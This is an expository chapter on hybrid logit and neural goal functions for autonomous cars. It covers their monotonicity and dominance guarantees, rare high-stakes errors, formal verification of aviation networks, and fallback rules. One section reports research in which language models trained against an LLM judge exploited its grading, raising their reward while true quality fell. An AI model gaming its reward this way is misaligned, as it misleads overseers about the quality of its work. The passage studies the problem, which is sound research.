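A monotone network guarantees the direction of an effect, but it has no table where the public can check how much property damage counts as equal to a broken leg. A hybrid model keeps such a table for some attributes and uses a network for the rest. The network can add a term to the formula, set the formula's weights, or correct a formula whose weights stay frozen. Which checks still work depends on which of these roles the network has.

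### A learned term beside the formula

Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, divide the score into two parts:

U = f(x) + r(z)

Here f is a weighted sum of the attributes x, and r is a network that takes other features z as input. Training fits f and r jointly.

Suppose the formula f gives −2 for each level of injury and −0.5 for each level of damage, and the network r handles the victim's age and responsibility, because people disagree about whether these should raise or lower the score. If two manoeuvres endanger the same person, r adds the same amount to both scores, so f alone determines the choice. The monotonicity and dominance checks on injury and damage then only require both weights to be negative.

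If the manoeuvres endanger different people, r no longer cancels. With r = +5 for one person and −2 for another, killing the first (injury level 3) scores −6 + 5 = −1, while slightly injuring the second (level 1) scores −2 − 2 = −4. The car would kill one person to avoid a minor injury to another, although both weights in the table are correct. Haj Yahia and colleagues point out that such a term is unbounded, which may cause problems with new inputs, and they recommend bounding it. A developer could replace r with 0.9·tanh(r/0.9), which stays between −0.9 and 0.9. The term could then shift the gap between two options by at most 1.8, less than the 2 points that one level of injury is worth.

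If an attribute enters both parts, its weight in the readable part no longer gives its full effect on the score. If injury also goes into the network, for example, its total slope is −2 plus the slope of r. If r rises by 2.5 per level of injury, each added level raises the score by 0.5, even though the published table still lists −2. Sifringer and colleagues therefore require that r not depend on any attribute whose weight people will interpret.

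The test used 100 artificial datasets with known true weights and 1,000 training choices each. When the parametric core and the learned part had separate inputs, the ratio of two weights was off by 11% on average, about the same as with the true formula. When every variable entered both parts, the average error was 460%. But the two hybrids predicted 76% and 75% of new choices correctly, so comparing their accuracy would hardly have revealed the problem.

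Keeping the inputs separate may not be enough either. A car's speed is closely related to how badly it injures someone, so a network that takes in speed can absorb part of the effect of injury. In the artificial data, correlations of up to 0.4 between a formula variable and a network input did almost no harm, and the hybrid's weights were still better than those of plain logits at correlations of up to 0.8.

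The choice of inputs can greatly change the trade-offs. For the Swissmetro survey, the published weights imply a value of 1.93 francs per minute of travel in the plain logit and 1.06 francs in a hybrid with only time, cost and frequency in its formula. (The paper's results table lists the inverse ratios, 0.52 and 0.94.) The hybrid fits the data much better, but nobody knows the true value of a minute for these travellers.

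### Learned weights on a linear formula

An added term can't make an injury count for more in one situation than in another. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, consider this too restrictive. In TasteNet, the hybrid that Feng and colleagues later tested on travel data, the network sets the weights:

U = w₁(z)·x₁ + w₂(z)·x₂ + …

In the travel application, x holds times and costs, and z describes the traveller. If the network's last step turns its output b into −exp(−b), every weight is negative for every possible z. The score then falls whenever a harm in x gets worse, including in cases unlike the training data.

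Extrapolation in x is easy to predict, since doubling the number of victims always doubles the penalty, but extrapolation in z is much less predictable. If b drifts from 0 to 10 for an unfamiliar z, the weight shrinks from −1 to about −0.00005, and the harm has almost no effect on the goal function's value.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that a developer puts into z. Suppose the weight on physical injury is −2.0 when the victim suffers moderate distress and −1.2 when the victim suffers severe trauma. An injury of level 2 then scores −4.0 with distress and −2.4 with trauma, so the worse outcome gets the higher score. This can't happen if z contains only things that are the same for every manoeuvre, such as the weather or the person whose values the function represents. All options then share one set of negative weights, and both the monotonicity and the dominance check pass. (They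 also have to share the same constant. Han and colleagues give each mode of transport its own constant and its own weight on travel time, so in their application a dominated option could still win.)

Han and colleagues first tested TasteNet on artificial choices in which the value of time depended on combinations of income, full-time work and flexible hours. TasteNet predicted 78.6% of new choices correctly, the same share as the true formula, while two logit models that lacked some of the combinations predicted about 72%. For 200 new people, its estimates of the value of time were off by 1.6% on average, compared with 10% and 14% for the logit models.

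On the Swissmetro data, TasteNet scored 70.3%, while three logit models scored between 66.0% and 67.8%. Han and colleagues trust TasteNet's individual weights more because it predicts better. This argument is reasonable for the artificial data, where they could check the weights, but weaker for real data, because the hybrid with the 460% error also predicted well.

### A frozen logit with a correction

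Wang and colleagues designed their adapter to keep a logit's price response and still benefit from the tabular foundation models that had failed their audit. First, they fit an ordinary logit whose cost and time weights are forced to be negative. Then they freeze all its weights and train a small network g to correct its scores:

U(option k) = w·xₖ + gₖ(q)

The list q contains the choice probabilities that the foundation model predicts for the case. The correction starts at zero, so the second stage begins with exactly the logit's predictions. For the training cases, Wang and colleagues compute q in five batches, each time leaving out the answers for that batch. Otherwise q would contain information about those answers, and the network would learn to rely on it too heavily.

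The adapter provably has exactly the same trade-off ratios as the logit, as long as q stays fixed while the analyst changes an attribute, because gₖ(q) is then constant. For example, the toy function has coefficients of −1.79 per level of injury and −0.69 per level of damage. If the correction adds 0.8 to option A, one more level of injury in A still lowers its score by 1.79 and one more level of damage still lowers it by 0.69, so the ratio is still 2.6. The result holds for any foundation model and any correction network.

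A second proposition explains why the weights have to be frozen. Suppose each option's injury level could be calculated exactly from q. Training both parts together could then change the injury weight from −1.79 to −0.79 and make the correction subtract the injury level. Every case in the data would keep its score, so the likelihood would not change and couldn't determine which weight is right. With q fixed, however, one more level of injury would lower the score by only 0.79, and the trade-off ratio would be 1.1 instead of 2.6.

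In practice, q contains only partial information about costs. When Wang and colleagues trained both parts together, the cost weight shrank by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3 on the two travel datasets. On the wearables data it roughly doubled, even though q was most informative about prices there. The proposition doesn't predict either change. It shows only that the data don't determine the weight, so the weight after training can depend on the starting values.

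A simpler hybrid, which adds a multiple of log q to the logit and fits everything together, was 0.5 to 1.3 points more accurate than the adapter. But the hybrid's cost weight reached zero in 16 of 50 fits, although Wang and colleagues list a 100% monotonicity pass rate for it.

Sifringer and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about training. When they fitted both parts together on artificial data, they recovered weights of −1.95 and 1.0, where the true values were −2 and 1. When they fitted the formula first and froze it, the weights kept all the errors of the plain logit. The two results are compatible because their network received none of the formula's attributes, while the adapter's correction receives them indirectly through q. Freezing stops the correction from changing the weights, but any errors from the first fit remain.

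Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter inherits any misspecification of its logit. If they had built the adapter on the critical table from the vehicle survey, it would still have given a minor infraction more weight than the difference between a severe injury and a death. They suggest that TasteNet could replace the logit in the first stage, which would allow different trade-offs for different people.

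### Accuracy among models with guarantees

For people whose choices were not in the training data, the adapter was 1.5 to 6.8 percentage points more accurate than the logit, and it passed every price test. On the Swiss data, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 70.5% with Mitra and 71.6% with TabPFN. It rose from 71.7% to 73.2% for London households, and from 62.8% to about 66% for buyers of wearables. The Swiss gains are rather uncertain because the test included only 178 people, and the interval for the gain with Mitra is 2.6 to 9.2 points.

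The next table compares models that all passed the monotonicity check for cost. Most test choices in the two travel columns came from people who also appeared in the training data, so those figures overstate the performance of models that can learn individual habits.

| Model | Swiss travel | London travel | Wearables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 63.6% | 70.8% | 62.8% |
| Monotone network | 63.1% | 52.6% | 64.0% |
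| TasteNet | 70.2% | 72.4% | 63.4% |
| Adapter with Mitra | 76.2% | 72.9% | 66.1% |
| Adapter with TabPFN | 74.9% | not tested | 66.4% |

The monotone network's poor result in London is weak evidence about such networks in general, because Wang and colleagues used the least flexible design, non-negative weights with ReLU units. TasteNet came within half a point of the adapter in London without a foundation model. Wang and colleagues also trained a logit to imitate each foundation model's predictions. It stayed within 0.3 points of the ordinary logit, so the linear formula limited its performance, not the training data.

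Moral surveys are usually much smaller than these datasets. When Wang and colleagues gave Mitra only a tenth of the Swiss examples, about 900 choices, the adapter's gain over the logit fell from 12.6 to 6.2 points.

### When the prediction is recomputed

The guarantee on trade-offs depends on holding q fixed. Wang and colleagues do this because they want to know how a particular traveller would respond to a higher price, with the foundation model's assessment of that traveller unchanged. But the foundation model takes prices as inputs, so running it again with the new price changes q and therefore the correction.

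Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters by raising costs by 10% and recomputing q. On the Swiss data, the predicted loss of customers was 2.6 to 8.3 times as large as with q fixed. The value of time in a typical travel case differed from the logit's by 10% to 38%, depending on the dataset and the option. For one option, the difference was more than 1,600% in the worst tenth of cases.

The direction reversed in one of the 14 combinations of dataset, foundation model and option. In 8 of 10 fits, a higher cost of driving in London increased the predicted share of drivers, by an average of 0.01 percentage points. The raw foundation model had the wrong direction in four combinations, so the logit core prevented most of the errors. But these are changes in total market share, which don't show how often the direction reverses in individual cases.

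A travel analyst can keep q fixed because the analysis starts from an observed traveller. A car choosing between manoeuvres has only hypothetical outcomes, and each one is a new input. Suppose manoeuvre A causes damage of level 1 and no injury, and B causes the same damage and an injury of level 1. The toy function puts A ahead by 1.79. If the foundation model wrongly predicts that most people would choose B, and the correction gives B an advantage of 2, the car chooses B and injures someone for no benefit. The proposition still holds, because it concerns the slopes at a given q, while the dominance check compares the total scores of two options.

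The correction is useful only if it sometimes overrules the formula. Its gain of 6.8 points for new Swiss travellers means that it changed the top option in at least 6.8% of cases. The trade-off ratios don't explain the model's choice in those cases.

If the developer instead computed q once, for some reference case, and used it for every decision, the model would lose its extra accuracy. The correction would add the same constants every time, so the car would follow the logit, perhaps with a bias towards whichever manoeuvre the software lists first.

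Removing dominated manoeuvres before scoring would prevent the needless injury, but not every failure of monotonicity. A more severe injury might change the foundation model's prediction so that the car chooses a manoeuvre it would have rejected if the injury were milder and everything else were the same.

A limit on the correction is more reliable. If the correction can favor either option by at most 0.8, recomputing q can shift the gap between them by at most 1.6. One level of injury changes the formula's gap by 1.79, so the monotonicity and dominance checks hold for injury whatever the foundation model predicts. One level of damage changes it by only 0.69, so the limit would have to be below 0.35 for the checks to hold for damage too. The correction would then decide only cases where the formula scores the two options almost equally, and much of its accuracy gain might disappear.

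### A network as critic of the formula

A developer can also use a neural network to find what a formula misses, add it to the formula, and leave the network out of the machine. Sifringer and colleagues report that Bentz and Merunka did this with brand choices in 2000. They trained a network, looked for nonlinear effects and interactions in its output, and added these to a logit model, which then predicted slightly better.

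To find gaps in their Moral Machine formula, Agrawal and colleagues compared it with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers, a method they call scientific regret minimization. If only 25 people answer a dilemma and opinion is evenly split, the observed share has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a 15-point difference from the formula could easily be chance. The network also learns from similar dilemmas, so its prediction contains less of this noise, and a consistent difference between it and the formula is more likely to point to a missing feature.

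The formula from the vehicle survey by Gros and colleagues can't represent some participants' view that a victim's responsibility matters less if the victim is a child. A network trained on enough answers would predict a smaller effect of responsibility for children, and an analyst who noticed the difference could add a separate weight to the formula. Before that weight goes into a car, people can discuss whether they want it, and the auditor has to repeat the checks.

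An added-term hybrid can also be used to test the formula. Sifringer and colleagues suggest that if the learned term improves predictions only slightly, the formula was already good. In a small Swiss travel survey with 1,376 usable answers, adding the term raised test accuracy from 76.7% to 79.2%. A developer could fit such a hybrid to see how much the formula misses, and then install only the formula.

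The main drawback of this approach is the amount of work it takes. Han and colleagues consider Bentz and Merunka's version practical only for simple problems, because someone has to interpret the network by hand. An analyst who tries many features will also find some that fit by chance, so each addition needs to be tested on answers that weren't used to find it. The revised formula may also never match the network's accuracy.

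For a goal function, the revised formula seems a better default than a hybrid, though in travel forecasting a hybrid's extra accuracy may well justify a part that nobody can read. When the formula alone determines the choice, an auditor can check everything that affects it. In a hybrid, the learned part matters most when it changes the choice the readable weights would give. Feng and colleagues object that any design with a formula brings back the analyst's subjective choices, but in a goal function many of those are moral choices that people have to make anyway.

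The network is useful for checking the formula only within the range of its data. Suppose the survey covered accidents with at most five victims, and the formula and the network give different results for one with 20. The difference may come only from the slope of the network's last linear segment, so the analyst should ask more participants about that case before changing the formula.

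## Why the checks matter most for rare, high-stakes decisions

An accident with 20 victims is so rare that a car's developers will probably never find one in their test data. Suppose such an accident arises once in a million decisions, and the developers test the goal function on 10,000 randomly drawn cases. There is a 99% chance that the test set contains no such accidents. Across all decisions, a function that gets every one of them wrong has an average accuracy 0.0001 percentage points lower than an otherwise identical function that gets them all right.

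Enlarging the test set helps only slowly. The developers would need about 3 million random cases for a 95% chance of including at least one such accident, and about 100 million to estimate the error rate in these accidents to within 10 percentage points. But a fleet of cars that makes 10 million decisions a day would face ten such accidents daily.

Rare errors can cause most of the harm. If a function makes a minor error in 1% of its decisions, and each causes one unit of harm, the average harm from these errors is 0.01 units per decision. If it also makes one error per million decisions that causes a million units of harm, that error adds an average of 1 unit per decision, a hundred times as much.

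Writing rare cases by hand and testing them separately works for the cases developers think of. For the others, conventional software engineering relies on coverage, which means running every part of the program during testing. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk on putting neural networks into aircraft, points out that 100% coverage of a network is too easy to reach and can't reveal unintended behaviour.

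A property that holds for all inputs holds in rare cases too. If a proof shows that more injuries never raise the score for up to 1,000 victims, it covers an accident with 20 victims even if nobody tested that case. But even a proof that covers every attribute settles only the small minority of choices in which one option dominates the other. In the rest, the car's choice still depends on how the function trades one attribute against another.

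### Maximising searches for the errors

A test set shows how often a function is wrong on randomly drawn cases, but a machine that maximises the score doesn't choose its actions at random. Suppose the function scores one in every 1,000 possible actions far too high. A random action has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. If the machine compares 100 actions and takes the one with the highest score, the chance is almost 10%, and with 1,000 actions it is 63%.

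Even errors that average out to zero make the highest-scoring action look better than it is. If 100 actions are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is on average 2.5 too high.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers to a prompt. The reward model's score gives 60% weight to true acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the model has wrongly learned to reward.

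| Answer | How often it comes up | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score correctly ranks 92% of random pairs of different answers, but a machine that can choose freely among the three always picks the worst. The next table extends the example to a machine that draws several answers at random and keeps the highest-scoring one.

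| Answers drawn | Chance that answer 3 wins | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little searching improves the result because answer 1 is usually better than answer 2. With more searching, the score keeps rising but the true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this regime as over-optimisation and describes a 2023 experiment with reward models that found the same rise and decline.

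An imperfect score doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It ranks the answers exactly as the true reward does, so more searching can't exploit the error. Errors do harm when they favour particular actions, as when a score rises again beyond five victims.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured over-optimisation in language models that they trained on medical and scientific questions. Another language model, the training judge, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that it counted as met. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much graded the same answers to separate test questions.

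On the medical test, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%.

The stronger judge is also a language model, so its scores aren't ground truth. A constant bias in either judge can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions, but Yang and colleagues concede that this comparison can't rule out a bias that changes as the trained model changes. Leaving a random half of the criteria out of the reward at each step made the score harder to exploit and shrank the fall on scientific questions to 16.4 points, but most of the decline remained.

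The reward in this experiment was a readable weighted sum, which passes a monotonicity check on the criteria if no weight is negative. Training exploited the judge's assessments of the criteria rather than the weighted sum. In the late medical runs, the training judge counted about 40% of the criteria as met when the stronger judge did not.

A car has the same weakness if another program predicts the injuries that each manoeuvre will cause. If that program wrongly predicts no injury for one swerve out of a hundred, even a monotone goal function will favour that swerve. The developers therefore have to test the predictions too, especially for the manoeuvres that the goal function ranks highest, not just for random ones. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tests reward models this way, comparing each answer's rank in a pool of candidates with its true quality.

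### A prostate cancer model that contradicted doctors

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) directly tested what shape constraints change in a high-stakes medical setting. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, they used records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients in the United States to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. They asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival if all others stayed the same. Based on the answers and further discussion with a clinical colleague, they chose nine features whose increase should only lower the chance of survival, including age, tumour stage and the blood level of PSA, a protein marker for the disease.

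They then trained ensembles of decision trees with and without these nine constraints. The unconstrained model learned from more than 68,000 patients, but its predicted survival still rose at some points as tumour stage or PSA level increased. These reversals occurred both where patients were plentiful and where they were few, so more data would not necessarily remove them.

The constraints removed the reversals without lowering the AUC (ranking accuracy), which was 0.77 for both models. With 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained model was more accurate. When the researchers deliberately imposed all nine constraints in the wrong direction, performance was significantly worse for every size of training set. So nine wrong constraints at once were detectable from the data, but the reversals in the unconstrained model did not show up in the ordinary performance measures.

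Vallon and colleagues looked for reversals in plots that average the predictions over all test patients, but averaging can hide reversals that affect only some patients. If a later tumour stage raises predicted survival by 5 points for one patient in ten and lowers it by 1 point for the rest, the average falls by 0.4 points and the plot looks correct. A monotonicity constraint on the model applies to each patient, so it also removes the reversals hidden by averaging.

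The researchers also tested whether clinicians could recognise the better-behaved model from individual cases. Six clinicians each reviewed 36 patients. For each patient, they saw a chart from each model showing the features that had most influenced its prediction, and chose the chart they considered better. They picked the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They picked it more often when the two charts differed more.

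The experiment was small, and its models learned from only 400 patients. Even so, it is a reason not to rely on experts who review a goal function's decisions one at a time. They can miss a reversal because they don't change one attribute and compare the two scores.

### Proofs for aircraft

Aviation engineers have begun to check monotonicity formally. In a thesis written with Airbus, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, Vidot (2022) examined a small neural network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. Each of the aircraft's four brakes can be in one of five states, from normal to released. If at least one brake gets worse and none gets better, the estimated distance should not become shorter. This is the same dominance relation used to compare harms, applied to brake states.

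The method divides the inputs into regions. For each pair of regions, a solver looks for two cases that differ only in the brakes, where the worse brakes give the shorter distance. If it finds none, the property holds throughout. Otherwise, a second search determines whether the property fails everywhere or only in part, and the program splits the mixed regions for the next round. After five rounds and less than ten hours on a laptop, Vidot had shown that the network violates the property in 1.39% to 1.61% of the input space.

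That share is not a failure rate for landings, because the violations could lie among combinations that almost never occur or among common ones. The method also locates the violations, so engineers can find out which landings they affect.

Vidot argues against requiring monotonicity everywhere, because this could make the estimates less accurate. He thinks an aircraft can still be certifiable if its designers know where the network fails and another function takes over there. In a later article on the same method, *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024), Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues say that regulators may make it mandatory to verify such properties.

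The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tested formal methods in a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. The project's network estimates how long mechanical bearings will last, and ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance. Cofer, who works at Collins, lists monotonicity, stability and robustness among the verified properties. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* says the tools need further development before they can handle larger models.

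Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe such a verification of a network of this type in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. To make it manageable, they replaced each property of the whole network with local properties at the points of the test dataset. Each proof therefore covers inputs near a test point, while an ordinary test covers only the point itself, but the proofs don't cover a rare case far from every test point.

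A proof search can also find an important failure. Cofer reports on a Boeing network for avoiding midair collisions. The solver confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one that is dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

Cofer thinks that, for now, only simple networks with a few numerical inputs of known limits can realistically be certified at the highest safety levels. A goal function with six attributes fits this description, but the camera system that identifies the pedestrians does not. Certification methods are still developing. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues base an approach on "overarching properties", a few general requirements for any approved system, and apply it to software that helps align an aircraft with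 a runway.

### The case for flexible models

A society that chooses its goal function only to avoid rare disasters could end up with one that makes errors every day. In the comparisons with new travellers, a hybrid with a learned correction predicted at least 1.5 percentage points more choices correctly than a plain logit. If the same gap held for moral choices, the logit would make at least 15,000 more errors per million decisions. An error that occurs once in a million decisions would have to be at least 15,000 times as bad as each of these to do as much harm in total.

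Smeele and colleagues give reasons to expect a large gap. Insisting on treating a patient in need may reduce the total benefit to all patients, but it respects that patient's right to care. Under a weighted sum of benefits, this choice is a mistake. Flexible models can also learn from text and images, so they can use details that no list of attributes contains. This is an advantage because most participants in the vehicle survey said that its six attributes didn't fully define such decisions.

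People's moral judgements may not form a single scale. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. One group of participants had to pick a patient. Another group could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

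If people flip a coin only when they consider the patients equal, each flip should count as half a vote for each patient. Counted that way, the patient with more support in each question would have received 77% of the votes in the group that could flip a coin, compared with 83% in the group that had to choose. A statistical test rejected chance as the only explanation for the difference. One alternative model that McElfresh and colleagues propose is that people hesitate unless one option is better in every respect. The weights in a goal function would then express trade-offs that such a person declined to make.

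A guarantee can also be wrong. If fewer deaths must always score higher and no attribute records deliberate killing, the function will rank a surgeon killing a healthy person to save five patients above letting the five die. A network trained on people's answers might have learned to avoid this. Its errors may also be confined to a few regions of the input space, whereas a mistaken constraint affects every car in every case.

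These objections are strongest against a weighted sum, and a monotone network can give the same guarantee on injuries with a more flexible function. Many of the 15,000 additional errors are also likely to be close calls, where either answer would satisfy about half of people.

A developer can also apply the constraint only to undisputed attributes, for example by requiring that a more severe injury to the same person, caused in the same way, never raises the score. This narrower guarantee leaves the surgeon's choice open and is much less likely to be wrong.

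The remaining argument for a formula is that people can contest its errors before anyone uses it. Anyone who adds up the critical weights from the vehicle survey can object that crossing into a bus lane outweighs the difference between a severe injury and a death. If the regulator limits the total penalty for breaking the law to less than that difference, legality alone can no longer make a car choose a death over a severe injury, even in untested cases. A developer who corrects the same error in a network by adding training examples has to check whether the correction holds in other cases.

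Contestability also takes work, because somebody has to publish the full table and others have to read it. If they do, a formula seems preferable for choices between severe harms, even if it predicts ordinary choices a little less well. If the attributes can't capture what people care about, a flexible model with a few constraints on physical harm is better, because a formula that omits a decisive fact gives wrong answers even when people can read it.

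### What to do with an unfamiliar case

Some cases will fall outside the data whichever model the developer chooses. If the machine detects such a case, it can hand the decision to a person, take a conservative default action, or apply a rule that people set in advance.

Any detector also raises false alarms. Suppose one catches 99% of the unusual cases that arise once in a million decisions, and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. In a million decisions, it will flag about 10,000 ordinary cases and about one unusual one. The fallback will mostly handle ordinary cases, so it must work acceptably in those too.

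Handing a decision over to a person makes sense when the decision can wait. A hospital allocating a kidney may have time to convene a committee, although the committee may be as undecided as the participants who wanted to flip a coin. There is no time to hand over when a car is about to hit someone. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, and the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s².

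| Delay before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| none | 21 km/h |
| 0.1 seconds | 27 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 43 km/h |
| 1 second | 50 km/h |

No person could understand the situation and answer in a tenth of a second, and even that delay would make the collision noticeably worse. Afterwards, the developers could collect the flagged cases, put the important ones to a panel or a new survey, and revise the function before the next similar accident, though this wouldn't help the first victims.

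A conservative default, such as braking hard and staying in the lane, needs almost no computation. The car can start braking at once and keep comparing manoeuvres while it slows down. However, it will sometimes hit a person it could have avoided by swerving onto an empty verge.

It isn't always clear which action is conservative. Airbus (2022) points out that overestimating braking distance is the safe error. An overestimate may send an aircraft to a longer runway unnecessarily, but an underestimate may send it off the end of a short one. There is no such safe error in a choice between two harms. If the car overestimates the danger to the pedestrian, it accepts more danger to its passengers, and vice versa.

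A stipulated rule can distinguish between cases that a default action treats alike. Under such a rule, the car might minimise expected deaths, then severe injuries, and stay in its lane if both are equal. The car can apply this rule in well under a millisecond, and the public can debate it beforehand. But people wrote the rule without knowing the case, so it can ignore what makes the case unusual. The rule also needs inputs. If the case is unfamiliar because the cameras can't identify the object ahead, the car can't count the people in danger and can only take the default action.

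Aircraft designers use a similar arrangement called runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches from a complex function to a simpler, trusted one when it detects danger. In a demonstration that Cofer presents, a neural network and a backup planner each produced a route around another aircraft, and a monitor predicted where both routes would lead before selecting one. Because the backup route was already available, the system could switch to it without computing a new one. The engineers also tested the system with a deliberately defective network. A car could likewise keep an emergency braking plan ready, though this would require some additional computing.

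Switching between the goal function and a fallback can break monotonicity even if both are monotone. Suppose the goal function covers accidents with up to five victims and gives five victims a score of −5, while the fallback gives every unfamiliar outcome a score of −4. A car that compares these scores will hit six people rather than five. To prevent this, the car has to rank all available manoeuvres with the same function, so if any outcome is unfamiliar, the fallback ranks them all.

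With that solution, adding a clearly worse option can change the car's choice between the others. Suppose the car can either cause a minor injury or demolish an empty building, and the goal function ranks the minor injury higher while the fallback rule selects demolishing the building. If a third manoeuvre would hit 20 people and also demolish the building, its unfamiliarity activates the fallback, and the car switches from causing the minor injury to demolishing the building. The car can avoid this by removing every dominated manoeuvre before checking whether any of the remaining ones is unfamiliar.
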